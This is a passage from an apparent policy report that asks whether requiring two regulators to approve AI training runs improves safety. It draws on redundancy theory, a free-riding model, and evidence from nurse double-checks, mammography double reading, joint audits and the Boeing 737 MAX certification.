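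His main example is the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Two rubber O-rings sealed a joint in the shuttle's booster rocket, the second as a backup in case the first leaked. On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, worried that the cold would stop the first O-ring from sealing properly. Four senior Thiokol managers initially supported a delay. All four changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second O-ring, but the cold then disabled both.

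Others have explained the accident differently from Sagan. The official inquiry, the Rogers Commission, stressed the pressure to launch on time. The sociologist Diane Vaughan blamed procedures through which NASA had gradually come to treat unusual results as acceptable. Sagan replies that neither account explains why people who had discussed the cold that evening did not press for a few more hours. The strongest support for his view is what the managers said afterwards about relying on the second seal. Their statements do not rule out the other two explanations, since people under pressure to launch would have welcomed a reason to feel safe.

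### Developers who lean on the regulators

Under dual approval, overcompensation would mostly occur among developers. A company that knows two authorities will examine its plans might spend less on its own safety team or propose a run it would otherwise have postponed. It might also increase scale more in one step than it would otherwise have risked, which would make forecasts based on smaller runs less reliable. Governments could react the same way, for instance by permitting larger runs because two bodies now check them.

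A second reviewer may also make developers more careful. If two reviewers together are more likely to refuse a dangerous run, a developer has more reason to fix the problem before applying, because a refusal delays it and costs it money. Whether developers become more or less careful probably depends on what they fear most. A company that worries mainly about refusal will prepare better for two strict reviewers, while one that worries mainly about causing an accident may take less care because it relies on the reviewers to prevent one.

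Norman adds a fourth problem to Sagan's three. When safety rules get in the way of the work, the most dedicated workers find ways around them, such as propping open a locked door with a wastebasket. A developer's engineers might similarly split one large run into several that each fall below the approval threshold, and they would be more tempted to do so if they faced two slow reviews instead of one.

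### Is the effect strong enough to matter?

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, mainly replies that Sagan showed extra guards could reduce security, but not that they do. Bunn accepts that guards influence one another and adds reasons why more of them could be worse. A site that expands its guard force in a hurry may make existing guards work longer hours, lower its hiring standards or hold down pay. Interviews suggested that all three were happening at some American nuclear plants after 2001. An international AI body recruiting quickly from a small pool of experts could face the same difficulties.

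But Bunn also argues that having more people can make each one more effective. Guards at some plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. With enough colleagues to win, they would be more likely to stay and fight. Something similar could be true of a small national regulator facing a powerful company. Its staff might think it futile to refuse a run that the government wants, and refuse only if they expect an international body to do the same.

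Sagan's and Bunn's figures also show how much the result depends on the way effectiveness falls as guards are added. In Sagan's shirking example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead uses a proportional reduction, in which each new guard leaves the others with 85%, or in a milder version 95%, of the effectiveness they had. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming they succeed or fail independently.

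| Effect of each extra guard on the others | One guard | Two guards | Five guards | Six guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 15 points (Sagan) | 75% | 84% | 56% | 0% |
| Multiply by 0.85 (Bunn) | 75% | 87% | 92% | 91% |
| Multiply by 0.95 (Bunn) | 75% | 92% | 99% | 99% |

Sagan's version collapses at six guards, which Bunn finds implausible because people experienced in securing such sites routinely post far more. The column for two guards matters most for dual approval. The second guard helps under all three assumptions, cutting the failure rate from 25% to 16%, 13% or 8%, compared with 6% if nobody shirks. None of these percentages comes from data. Bunn notes that nobody had published data on the strength of the effect, and recommends collecting some from exercises in which mock attackers try to break in. However, guards know when an exercise is under way, so they may shirk less than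 on an ordinary night.

Bunn also doubts that a single "effectiveness" figure is the right measure. Nuclear sites plan against a specified number of attackers with specified abilities. A larger guard force may add nothing against three attackers but a great deal against ten. This suggests specifying which dangers the reviewers of an AI training run must be able to detect, since a second approval could be pointless for obvious dangers but valuable for subtle ones.

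Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, goes further and calls redundancy, as Sagan discusses it, "of little relevance" to nuclear security. He would start from an analysis of the risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, reports that part of his objection is that guards are not really redundant, because one guard cannot necessarily do the whole job. This objection is much weaker for regulators, because either one can stop a run by refusing it. The two are therefore redundant in the engineer's sense, provided each can examine the evidence for itself.

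### A simulation of Sagan's three mechanisms

Navid Ghaffarzadegan built a computer model to test which of Sagan's mechanisms could make security worse. In the model, two facilities each need five fully effective guards but start with eight between them, so security is at 80% of the target. Managers notice the shortfall after a delay and hire until it is gone. Without any of Sagan's mechanisms, security rises to the target and stays there.

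With common-mode error switched on, some recruits are infiltrators. The managers can properly supervise only about ten guards, and beyond that the chance of infiltration rises steeply. Security improves at first, then falls before it reaches the target. The managers respond by hiring more guards, which lets in more infiltrators.

Social shirking alone did not cause this kind of reversal. Ghaffarzadegan assumed that guards would be 70% effective when there were 20% more than necessary, 60% effective with 50% more, and 55% effective with at least double the necessary number. Security still reached its target, but with far more guards than the job required. Shirking did make common-mode error worse, because managers needed to hire more people to make up for the lost effort.

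That result is less reassuring for dual approval than it looks. On Ghaffarzadegan's assumptions, twelve guards at 70% effort are equivalent to 8.4 attentive ones, and it takes about 17 to match ten who do not shirk. The simulated managers can keep hiring until they reach that number, but a dual approval scheme has only two authorities and cannot make up for reduced care by adding more.

Overcompensation did not reduce security by itself. Managers opened more risky facilities when they felt secure and cut back when they felt insecure, which kept the system permanently close to its limit. However weak the terrorists were at the start, the number of facilities grew until the guards could only just protect them, and common-mode error could then push the system past that limit. The terrorists' initial strength affected only how long this took. The AI equivalent would be developers attempting more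 dangerous runs until the reviewers could only just cope.

Ghaffarzadegan restored security in the simulation by expanding supervision along with the guard force. The model contains no measurements of real guards, so it shows what follows from Sagan's ideas but does not test whether they are true.

### A small model of two reviewers' effort

The guards' strengths add up in that simulation, but when two reviewers look for a danger, only one has to find it. Individual efforts can combine in several ways. Hirshleifer (1983) defined the weakest-link rule, under which the lowest contribution determines the result, and the best-shot rule, under which the highest one does. Varian applies both to system reliability, along with a third case in which the total effort counts.

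Hirshleifer associates the weakest-link rule with situations where everyone has a veto. Starting a training run is a weakest-link problem because both regulators must approve it. Catching a danger is close to a best-shot problem because one alert reviewer can stop the run. In a pure best-shot problem, the person with the most at stake does all the work, and everyone else can leave it to them. Reviewing is less extreme because success depends partly on chance, so a less thorough reviewer may still notice something that a more thorough one missed.

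The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Each reviewer chooses a probability q of catching a danger. This takes effort ½kq², where k sets how much effort care requires, so doubling q quadruples the effort. If a dangerous run starts, each reviewer bears the full loss L. Let s = L/k, which measures a reviewer's stake relative to the effort of care, and suppose that s lies between 0 and 1.

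A reviewer working alone chooses q to minimise

L(1 − q) + ½kq².

A little more care reduces the expected loss at a rate of L and raises the cost at a rate of kq. The reviewer increases its care until these rates are equal, at q = L/k = s. With s = 0.9, it catches 90% of dangers.

Now add a second reviewer. The loss happens only if both miss, so the first reviewer minimises

L(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) + ½kq₁²,

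which gives q₁ = s(1 − q₂). The more it expects the other to catch, the less care it takes. The other reviewer reasons in the same way, and the two choices are consistent only when both are

q = s/(1 + s).

Each reviewer then misses a danger with probability 1/(1 + s), and the joint miss rate is 1/(1 + s)².

| s | Miss rate of one reviewer alone | Miss rate of each of two reviewers | Joint miss rate |
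|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 80% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 67% | 44% |
| 0.62 | 38% | 62% | 38% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 57% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 53% | 28% |

At s = 0.5, adding a second reviewer reduces the miss rate from 50% to 44%, but at s = 0.9 it raises the rate from 10% to about 28%. The miss rates with one and two reviewers are equal when 1 − s = 1/(1 + s)², which simplifies to s² + s = 1 and gives s ≈ 0.62. The second approval therefore helps only when a lone reviewer would be fairly careless. Careful reviewers have more effort to withdraw and more reason to trust each other, so requiring a second approval makes misses more likely.

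### What would change the result

How steeply the cost of care rises matters most. With a cost of ½kq², perfect care has a finite cost, and once the miss rate is low, each further halving of it costs less than the one before. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) solves the problem for any number of reviewers and a general cost function, with every reviewer punished if all of them miss an error. Each reviewer's care always falls as more reviewers join. The team as a whole improves only if reducing one's own miss rate by 1% raises the marginal cost of reducing it further by more than 1%.

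Cheng's condition is easier to grasp through the price of halving the miss rate. Suppose that a single reviewer misses 10% of dangers in each case:

| Price of each further halving of the miss rate | Miss rate of each of two reviewers | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| eventually falls, as with ½kq² | 53% | 28% |
| always the same | 32% | 10% |
| doubles every time | 22% | 4.6% |

If each halving of the miss rate takes the same effort, two reviewers split the work one would do alone and the joint miss rate stays the same, much like the victim's chances of getting help in the seizure experiment. If each halving takes twice as much effort as the last, adding a second reviewer cuts the joint miss rate by more than half, even though each reviewer misses twice as many dangers as a lone reviewer would.

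The bottom row seems the most realistic for AI, because a reviewer who has found the obvious dangers is left with the subtle ones. That favours a second approval. But a danger that is hard for one reviewer to find is probably hard for the other too, so the increasing difficulty that limits free-riding also tends to make both reviewers miss the same dangerous runs.

The model's result is much worse when the reviewers share blame. If they split the loss equally, each acts as if its stake were s/2, and the joint miss rate becomes 1/(1 + s/2)². That is 48% at s = 0.9 and 64% at s = 0.5, where one reviewer who bears the whole loss would miss 50%. With this cost function, two reviewers who split the loss never do better than one who bears all of it, whatever the value of s. Penalties could restore or exceed the full stake if governments were willing to impose them on each authority separately.

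The reviewers may also care to different degrees. If the national regulator has s = 0.9 and the international body has s = 0.5, the national regulator catches 82% of dangers and the international body only 9%. Together they miss about 17%, more than the national regulator would miss alone. This is close to Hirshleifer's best-shot rule, because the authority with less at stake leaves almost all the work to the other.

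So far each reviewer has predicted the other's effort correctly. Suppose instead that both have s = 0.9 and each wrongly believes that the other still catches 90% of dangerous runs, as it would alone. Each then catches only 9%, and 83% get past both. Two authorities that know little about each other's work could easily make this mistake, particularly if their reputations date from when each reviewed alone.

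The order of the reviews matters too. If the national regulator goes first and the international body can see how much work it did, then at any s of 0.5 or more the national regulator does best by doing nothing, because the international body will respond by working as hard as a lone reviewer. The joint miss rate is then the same as a single reviewer's. Real regulators have legal duties that would stop them from doing nothing, and a required minimum amount of work would limit the loss of care in all these cases. The model also leaves out professional pride, the harm of refusing safe runs and the encouragement that Bunn thinks people get from working alongside others. Its results are therefore better read as warnings about which way care might move than as forecasts of the size of the change.

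### When reduced care and shared mistakes combine

The effort model also assumes that, at a given level of care, the two reviewers err independently. With shared mistakes included, two approvals are safer than one only if

first reviewer's new miss rate × second reviewer's conditional miss rate < old miss rate of a single reviewer.

The "new" miss rate is the reviewer's miss rate when they know about the second approval, and the conditional miss rate must come from the same situation.

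Suppose that a lone reviewer misses 10% of dangerous runs, that dual approval doubles both miss rates to 20%, and that the correlation ρ between their misses is 0.5. The formula for correlated errors gives

0.20 × 0.20 + 0.5 × (0.20 × 0.80) = 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, or 12%.

Two approvals are then worse than one careful reviewer, whose rate is 10%. Neither effect alone would make them worse. The joint rate is 5.5% with the same correlation but no loss of care, and 4% with the same loss of care but no correlation.

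The more care the reviewers lose, the less overlap the scheme can tolerate. For a lone reviewer with a 10% miss rate, the limits are:

| Each reviewer's miss rate under dual approval | Conditional miss rate must be below | ρ must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 67% | 0.61 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.38 |
| 25% | 40% | 0.20 |
| 30% | 33% | 0.05 |

If each reviewer misses more than about 32% of dangerous runs, two reviewers together miss more than the original single reviewer did, even if they are fully independent. The effort model predicts that each reviewer misses 53% at s = 0.9, far above that threshold.

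The condition compares miss rates and leaves out any change in what developers propose. Adding a second reviewer can therefore meet the condition and still bring no benefit, if developers respond by proposing enough additional dangerous runs. If the joint miss rate is 5.5% and developers propose 1.8 times as many dangerous runs, about as many get through as with one reviewer. If the reviewers have also relaxed to a miss rate of 15% each, with ρ still at 0.5, the joint rate is 8.6%, and an increase of only about a sixth in dangerous proposals cancels the benefit.

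## Does a second check catch more errors when it is measured?

A second check usually catches some extra errors, but far fewer than you would predict by multiplying the two checkers' miss rates, and in some studies it catches none. Nobody has measured this for two regulators. The evidence comes from individuals who check each other's work: nurses about to give a medicine, volunteers watching an automated control room, and specialists reading breast X-rays. Most studies report only how many errors get past two people compared with one. A few also measure how much care each person takes or how often two people miss the same case.

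### Nurses checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviews 13 studies of this practice and rates three as good. One of the three found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no difference, and one reported only how often nurses followed the rule. None of the 13 examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

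The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), which recommends such checks for some medicines, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* that the review mainly showed a lack of good research. The research was thin. NursingCenter's *A Literature Review of Independent Double Checks* (2019) found that only seven of the 13 studies tested whether double-checking was associated with fewer errors, and five relied at least partly on self-reports or incident reports, which can miss errors. Even a favourable result could be small. *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison with 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines when one nurse checked and 2.12 when two did, but the researchers who made it doubted that the difference mattered clinically.

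A larger problem is that only three of the 13 studies reported whether the checks were independent or primed. In an independent check, the second nurse compares the medicine with the patient's chart without hearing what the first nurse found. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second some of the details, such as the drug's name, and the second nurse may then see what they expect to see.

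In 2016, observers at a Sydney children's hospital followed 298 nurses who gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children, and recorded which kind of check the nurses did. Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of those doses and explained the procedure step by step, with a flow chart. The nurses did some kind of double check on 93.5% of them, but only 36 doses, or 1%, received an independent one. The error rate was 72 per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without.

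This is a net result, and it applies only to primed checks, because 36 independent checks are too few to analyse. Only 231 doses went without a complete double check, so the comparison is also uneven. Where the policy left the choice to the nurses, doses that two nurses checked had 29 errors per 100, against 37 for the others. Less experienced nurses were more likely to ask for a second check, so a second check may help most when someone has a reason to want it.

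A hospital's records would not have revealed any of this. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 review, notes that a documented check need not have been an independent one. It lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons nurses skip the procedure. Even a check that covers the right step can fail. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors could still be corrected when two nurses did their double check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the step that contained the error and missed it.

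A March 2026 randomised trial, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, finally tested independent checks on a reasonable scale. In 41 two-hour simulations, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals checked medicines in which researchers had planted errors. Nurses caught 66.3% of the errors when one checked alone and 77.7% when two checked independently, so the miss rate fell from 33.7% to 22.3%. It would have fallen to about 11% if each nurse in a pair had worked as well as a lone nurse and their mistakes had been independent.

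The trial also measured reduced care by comparing nurses' results when they checked alone with their results as the first checker in a pair. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors alone than as first checkers. A second check did not improve this group's overall results, as they caught 73.0% of errors alone and 67.0% in pairs, a difference small enough to be chance. More experienced nurses caught 63.2% alone and 82.5% in pairs.

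The early-career nurses were, if anything, the better checkers when they worked alone, and they were the ones who gained nothing from a partner. The effort model in the previous section predicts this pattern, but these nurses may also have assumed that a colleague knew better. The trial cannot distinguish the two explanations.

Independence between checkers also matters outside hospitals. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) asked 198 people to work in pairs and spot misrouted trains during a 32-minute simulation. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. No one worked alone, so the experiment cannot show how much either kind of second check improves on a single check.

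### Two people watching the same machine

Control-room experiments measure reduced care most clearly, because a computer can log every check a person makes. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. Their tasks included looking up the raw readings behind each of 144 automatic diagnoses. The experimenters told each person in one group that they alone were responsible for this task. They told the other group that a partner at the next workstation was doing the same job and that only the team's result would count.

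People who worked alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, while people with a partner checked 85. Pairs covered 125, counting every diagnosis that at least one partner had checked. The difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant, and Cymek and colleagues conclude that reduced effort can cancel the whole gain from adding a second person.

That conclusion seems a little strong for an experiment with 36 participants. The number of diagnoses that nobody checked fell from about 32 to 19, which would be a useful improvement if it held up in a larger sample. But if two people had each worked as carefully as a lone participant and skipped diagnoses independently, only about seven would have gone unchecked. The pairs did worse than this because each partner took less care, not because partners tended to skip the same diagnoses. At their actual level of effort,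 independent skipping would have left about 25 unchecked, more than the 19 the pairs left.

The effect also grew during the session, as lone participants checked slightly more and people with partners slightly less. After the first eight minutes, the pairs' advantage had almost vanished. The automation never failed during the experiment, so the figures measure how much care people took, not how many dangers they missed.

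In earlier experiments that did include failures, Domeinski, Manzey and colleagues (2007) and Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013, with 46 participants) found that people who believed a partner was also monitoring checked less and were more likely to miss a failure. These experiments could not show whether a pair still did better than one person, because people working alone already checked almost everything. In the later *Redundant Automation Monitoring* experiments, loafing cancelled the gain from a second monitor. Participants who had a partner and expected no feedback on their own work found 25% fewer failures than people working alone.

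### Two specialists reading the same X-ray

Breast screening provides much more data. In England, two readers (radiologists or other trained specialists) examine each woman's mammograms, which are breast X-rays, and decide whether to recall her for further tests. Recalling a woman corresponds to a regulator refusing a training run, and clearing a woman who has cancer corresponds to approving one that should have been refused.

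Much of the evidence comes from the CO-OPS trial, which tested whether the order in which readers see breast X-rays affects their performance. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) used the trial's records of 805,206 women. Screening found 7,055 cancers, and only the second reader spotted 627 of them (8.9%). *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covered 99,013 Dutch screenings. The second reader added 82 cancers to the 616 that the first had found, but also led to 612 more recalls, 530 of them of women without cancer.

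The extra cancers in England were more often at an early stage, before any spread into surrounding tissue, and the invasive ones were smaller, averaging 14.2 mm against 16.7 mm. Doctors disagree about how much women gain from finding such cancers, since some would never have caused harm. The subtle dangers that a second AI regulator might find would not necessarily be less harmful, so this doubt may not apply to AI.

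These studies count what the second reader added. To find out how much both readers missed, one needs to know which of the women they cleared turned out to have cancer. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, provide the counts for 401,682 women whose two readers did not see each other's decisions. Cancer appeared in 6,856 of these women, either at that screening or by the next one, normally three years later:

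| Women with cancer | Second reader recalled | Second reader cleared |
|---|---|---|
| First reader recalled | 3,251 | 262 |
| First reader cleared | 418 | 2,925 |

The first reader cleared 3,343 of these women, and the second reader also cleared 2,925 of them. The second reader's conditional miss rate was therefore 87%, compared with a miss rate of 46% across all the women with cancer. The ρ defined earlier is about 0.8 here.

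This overstates how often both readers overlooked the same cancer, because many of the cancers were probably too small to see, or did not yet exist, at the time of the first X-ray. A stricter count leaves out the 2,504 cancers that appeared only at the next screening. Even if both readers had cleared all of those women, the second reader still missed at least 50% of the remaining cancers that the first had missed, compared with a miss rate of about 16% overall. That corresponds to a ρ of about 0.46, close to the 0.5 in the earlier examples. Some of the cancers that appeared between screenings may also have been invisible, so the true overlap among visible cancers could be lower.

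The broader count may still be the better guide for AI. If a danger does not appear in the developer's safety case, a second regulator who reads the same document is like a second reader of an X-ray that does not show the cancer.

In the same data, a rule of "recall if either reader objects" would have reduced the share of cancers missed from 49%, with the first reader alone, to 43%. It would also have raised false recalls from 4.3% to 5.8% of the women without cancer, because the two readers often raised false alarms about different women. Only 55% of the first reader's false alarms were also false alarms for the second. The readers' errors therefore overlapped more on missed cancers, where overlap does the most harm, than on false alarms.

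The breast screening figures don't measure reduced care. Every reader knew that a colleague would read the same X-rays, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had to use the first reader's decisions as a stand-in for a lone reader's. If first readers take less care because a second reading follows, a lone reader would have caught some of the 627 extra cancers.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from whether the second person sees the first one's answer. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) reports that in one part of the Dutch screening programme, screening caught 83.1% of cancers when the second reader could not see the first reader's decision and 75.5% when they could.

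In Cooper and colleagues' own study of 1,119,191 English women, however, second readers seem to have copied first readers' recalls but not their clearances. At a woman's first screening, if the first reader had recalled her, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time when they could see that decision and 69.8% when they could not. If the first reader had cleared her, the second reader recalled her about 2.3% of the time either way. Under dual approval, copying a refusal would not harm safety, but copying an approval would defeat the purpose of the second review.

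This is somewhat reassuring, but the data could easily hide a tendency to copy clearances. Nearly all the women were healthy, so a second reader would have cleared most of them anyway. The comparison also mixes different screening centres, and the centres or their patients probably differed in other ways, because first readers recalled fewer women in the blinded group too, although they never saw the other reader's decision. A regulator's approval would also be far more persuasive than a tick in a screening database, because it would come with a long written argument.

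In the control-room experiments, people put in less effort when they believed that somebody else was also checking, even though they could not see their partner's checks. Blinding two reviewers to each other's conclusions would not remove this effect, because each would still know that the other was checking.

Results are hard to compare because the targets differ in how rare they are. English screening found a cancer in about one woman in 115, while the 2026 nursing trial had 640 opportunities to catch an error in 1,160 doses, which often reminded the nurses that there were errors to find. When almost every case is safe, a first checker's approval is nearly always correct, and a second checker has good reason to trust it. People also find rare targets harder to detect. *Harnessing the Power of the Crowd Could Improve Screening Accuracy*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports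 that Brunel University researchers improved accuracy on both baggage scans and mammograms by averaging the answers of two independent participants. A second person can therefore help with rare targets if the two work independently. The proportion of training runs that are dangerous is unknown.

Finally, the studies differ in what happens when two people disagree. English screening centres send disagreements to arbitration, where a third reader or a group decides. In Taylor-Phillips and colleagues' data, the first reader recalled 4.76% of women and at least one of the two readers recalled 6.19%, but arbitration reduced the final figure to 4.08%. Double reading in England therefore found more cancers than a single reader would have, while recalling fewer women. It improved on both kinds of error, which an "either can block" rule cannot do.

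Arbitration can also discard a correct warning. In an earlier Dutch study, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009), double reading with discussion of disagreements raised the share of cancers detected from 63.9% to 68.6%, but in one case the discussion overruled a first reader who had flagged a cancer. Quinn and colleagues' figures suggest that warnings go unheeded more often in England. One or both readers had decided to recall at least 392 of the women whose cancers appeared after the screening. Some of these women may have had further tests that found nothing, so arbitration may not be to blame for all of these cases.

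Duijm and colleagues also found that who the second reader was made a large difference. Eight radiologists took part, but two specialised breast radiologists found 25 of the 37 cancers that only the second reader caught.

### Which settings resemble dual approval

Under dual approval, one objection is enough to stop the activity and nobody can overrule it, which is not always true in these settings.

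| Setting | What happens if only one person objects | Same structure as dual approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch breast screening without arbitration | The woman is recalled | Yes |
| Control-room experiments | One partner's check counts for both | Yes, for detecting a problem |
| Nurses checking a medicine | The dose should stop, but the two can discuss it | Partly |
| English breast screening | A third reader or a group decides | No |
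| Averaged answers of two observers | The average decides | No |

The Dutch programme is the closest match and the only setting in the table with expert reviewers, real cases and an unconditional veto. Its second reader found 13% more cancers, and the rate at which both readers missed a cancer depended heavily on blinding.

Nurses formally have a veto, but conversation can weaken it. In an earlier simulation with pairs of intensive-care and emergency nurses, seven of the 21 double-checking pairs noticed a planted error, compared with two of the 22 in the single-check group. Some pairs failed because the second nurse reassured a colleague who had rightly raised a concern. Two regulators who discuss a case before either has reached a decision could drop a valid objection in the same way.

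### Can nurses and volunteers tell us about expert agencies?

A regulator could reasonably object that these people have little in common with its staff. The checks in the Sydney hospital took about six minutes each, and a busy ward repeats them all day. Most of the control-room participants were students paid 15 euros or given course credit. An AI regulator's staff would be specialists with weeks for each application. The 2026 nursing trial partly supports this objection, since experienced nurses benefited greatly from a second check and the drop in care was largest among beginners.

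The objection works less well against shared mistakes. Readers in the English programme are experts who must read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, yet they still tended to miss cancers in the same women. Experts cannot find a danger that the evidence does not show. Expertise may also not help with difficult judgments. Participants in McMullan and colleagues' rail experiment were less accurate when they had to analyse information than when they only had to match it, and judging a safety case is almost entirely analysis.

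Laboratory studies may understate how much a second check reduces care. In Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, Cymek and her co-researchers note that loafing is hard to reproduce in a laboratory because participants know that someone is watching. They expect people to lose more motivation on long shifts of routine work with little feedback. Cymek also concedes that the question needs field studies of skilled workers. Reviewing a frontier training run is unlikely to be routine, but regulators would get very little feedback. A missed cancer usually comes to light within a few years, whereas regulators might never learn that they had wrongly approved a dangerous run if it happened to cause no accident.

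Checkers' tendency to miss the same errors is the result most likely to carry over to regulators, because it depends on the evidence as much as on the people. The drops in care, roughly a quarter in several of these studies, are a weaker guide to the size of the effect in an agency. They were measured in individuals who had no managers, legal duties or internal reviewers, any of which could make an agency more or less careful than its staff.

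## What has happened when two institutions both had to approve?

Regulators and large firms have managers, budgets and legal duties that the nurses and volunteers lacked, so decisions shared between institutions are more relevant evidence of how dual approval would work. Four cases are well documented, but only joint audits required every reviewer to agree, as dual approval would.

| Case | Did both have to say yes? | Effect of one refusal |
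|---|---|---|
| Two audit firms sign one company's accounts | Yes | The company has no clean joint opinion |
| US and European regulators approve one airliner | Yes, if it is to fly in both places | The aircraft stays out of the refuser's airspace |
| Several agencies rate one security | No, the seller chose how many to use | Often none, because the seller could leave that agency out |
| US and European regulators decide on one medicine | No, each decides for its own market | The medicine stays off one market |

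Nobody assigned companies, aircraft, securities or medicines to one reviewer or two at random. Companies with two auditors may have differed from companies with one in ways that affected their accounts, and the same problem weakens every comparison below.

### Two audit firms, one set of accounts

In a joint audit, two separate firms examine a company's accounts and sign a single opinion on whether the accounts are accurate. France has required joint audits of listed companies since 1966. As Velte (2017) explains, the European Commission proposed them more widely in 2010, after the financial crisis. It wanted one of the Big Four firms, which dominate the market, to work alongside a smaller one, but the EU's 2014 reform did not make this compulsory.

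*Do Joint Audits Improve or Impair Audit Quality?* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2014) presents a mathematical model in which a big firm and a small firm auditing together can collect less precise evidence than one firm would alone, because they may free-ride on each other. This runs against the usual argument for joint audits, that two auditors are better than one. In the earlier model of two reviewers' effort, an unequal pair could also do worse than its stronger member. The joint-audit model shows only that this can happen, and the result depends on which firms are paired.

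According to *Joint Audit The Bottom Line*, which gives the view of IFAC, the accountancy profession's international federation, Danish law required joint audits from 1930 to 2005. Companies could then choose, and by 2015 none of the 100 largest listed firms still had two auditors. Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen (2017), in *Consequences of the Abandonment of Mandatory Joint Audit*, studied listed Danish companies outside the financial sector from 2002 to 2010. They found that companies with joint audits paid higher fees but did not have measurably better accounts.

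"Better" here is measured by abnormal accruals. Accruals are revenues and costs that a company records at a different time from the cash payment, such as a sale on credit. They depend on judgment, which gives managers room to make the results look stronger. Researchers estimate how large a company's accruals should be, given its business, and treat the rest, the abnormal accruals, as a sign that the auditors may have been too lenient.

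A second Danish study, *From joint to single audits*, compared audits by one Big Four firm with joint audits by two Big Four firms and with joint audits by one Big Four firm and one smaller firm. It covered the year Denmark abolished mandatory joint audits and the two years after, and found no difference in abnormal accruals between single audits and either kind of joint audit. Most of the finance chiefs it surveyed also thought audit quality was the same, though their answers may have been biased because their companies paid for the second firm. If free-riding in mixed pairs were severe, their audits should have looked worse than those by a single Big Four firm, and they did not.

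The extra cost of a joint audit is clearer than the benefit. *Leaving a joint audit system* (Holm and Thinggaard, 2014) found that companies that switched to one auditor paid lower fees, at least in the short term. Audit Analytics' *Implications of the CMA's Call for a Joint Audit* cites a 2012 report by the consultancy London Economics that put the extra cost at 25% to 32%. This is well short of double, probably because joint auditors divide the work. Much of a company's accounts may therefore get one thorough check and one lighter one, whereas two AI regulators could each examine the whole safety case.

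The Danish results are weak evidence that a second auditor is useless. Abnormal accruals measure everyday bias in accounts, and the failure that matters most, a large concealed fraud, is too rare to show up among the listed companies of one small country. After 2005 companies could also choose whether to keep two auditors, and those that did may have had more complicated accounts. The studies do rule out a large, general improvement. If two auditors let through only a tenth as many problems as one, we would expect to see some sign of it.

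IFAC objects that requiring two auditors makes it harder to find enough eligible firms. An audit firm must not have a conflict of interest with the company it audits, and the biggest firms also sell advice to many of the companies that need audits. The same objection applies to AI, because few organisations can test frontier models and some already work for the developers.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

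An American airliner needs a certificate from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and, to fly in Europe, approval from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Both agencies approved the Boeing 737 MAX, with the FAA issuing its certificate in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both accidents, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Engineering News' *European Union aviation regulator has cleared Boeing 737 MAX* (2021) explains that the software took its data from a single sensor, so one false reading was enough to set it off.

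The FAA then convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Several findings in JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concern how little the FAA knew about MCAS. Many of Boeing's certification documents were revisions of those for the previous 737 and described the software piecemeal, and separate groups at the FAA received separate parts. Boeing had designed MCAS for certain high-speed turns and later extended it to low speeds, but did not update some key documents to describe the change. The analysis of what could go wrong reached the FAA too late to influence the design.

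The panel believed that FAA specialists would probably have demanded a special analysis if they had known the details, and that this analysis would probably have uncovered the danger. On this view, the specialists were competent to find the danger but lacked the evidence. An additional regulator reading the same scattered documents would have lacked it too.

The FAA also let Boeing do much of the checking. American law allows the FAA to authorise a company's own engineers to act on its behalf. The FAA initially delegated acceptance of about 40% of the certification plans to Boeing's unit of authorised engineers, and later delegated more, including safety documents about MCAS that it had at first kept for itself. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office supervising it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. JATR points out that most aviation authorities delegate in this way and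 that doing so does not in itself compromise safety, as long as the regulator stays closely involved.

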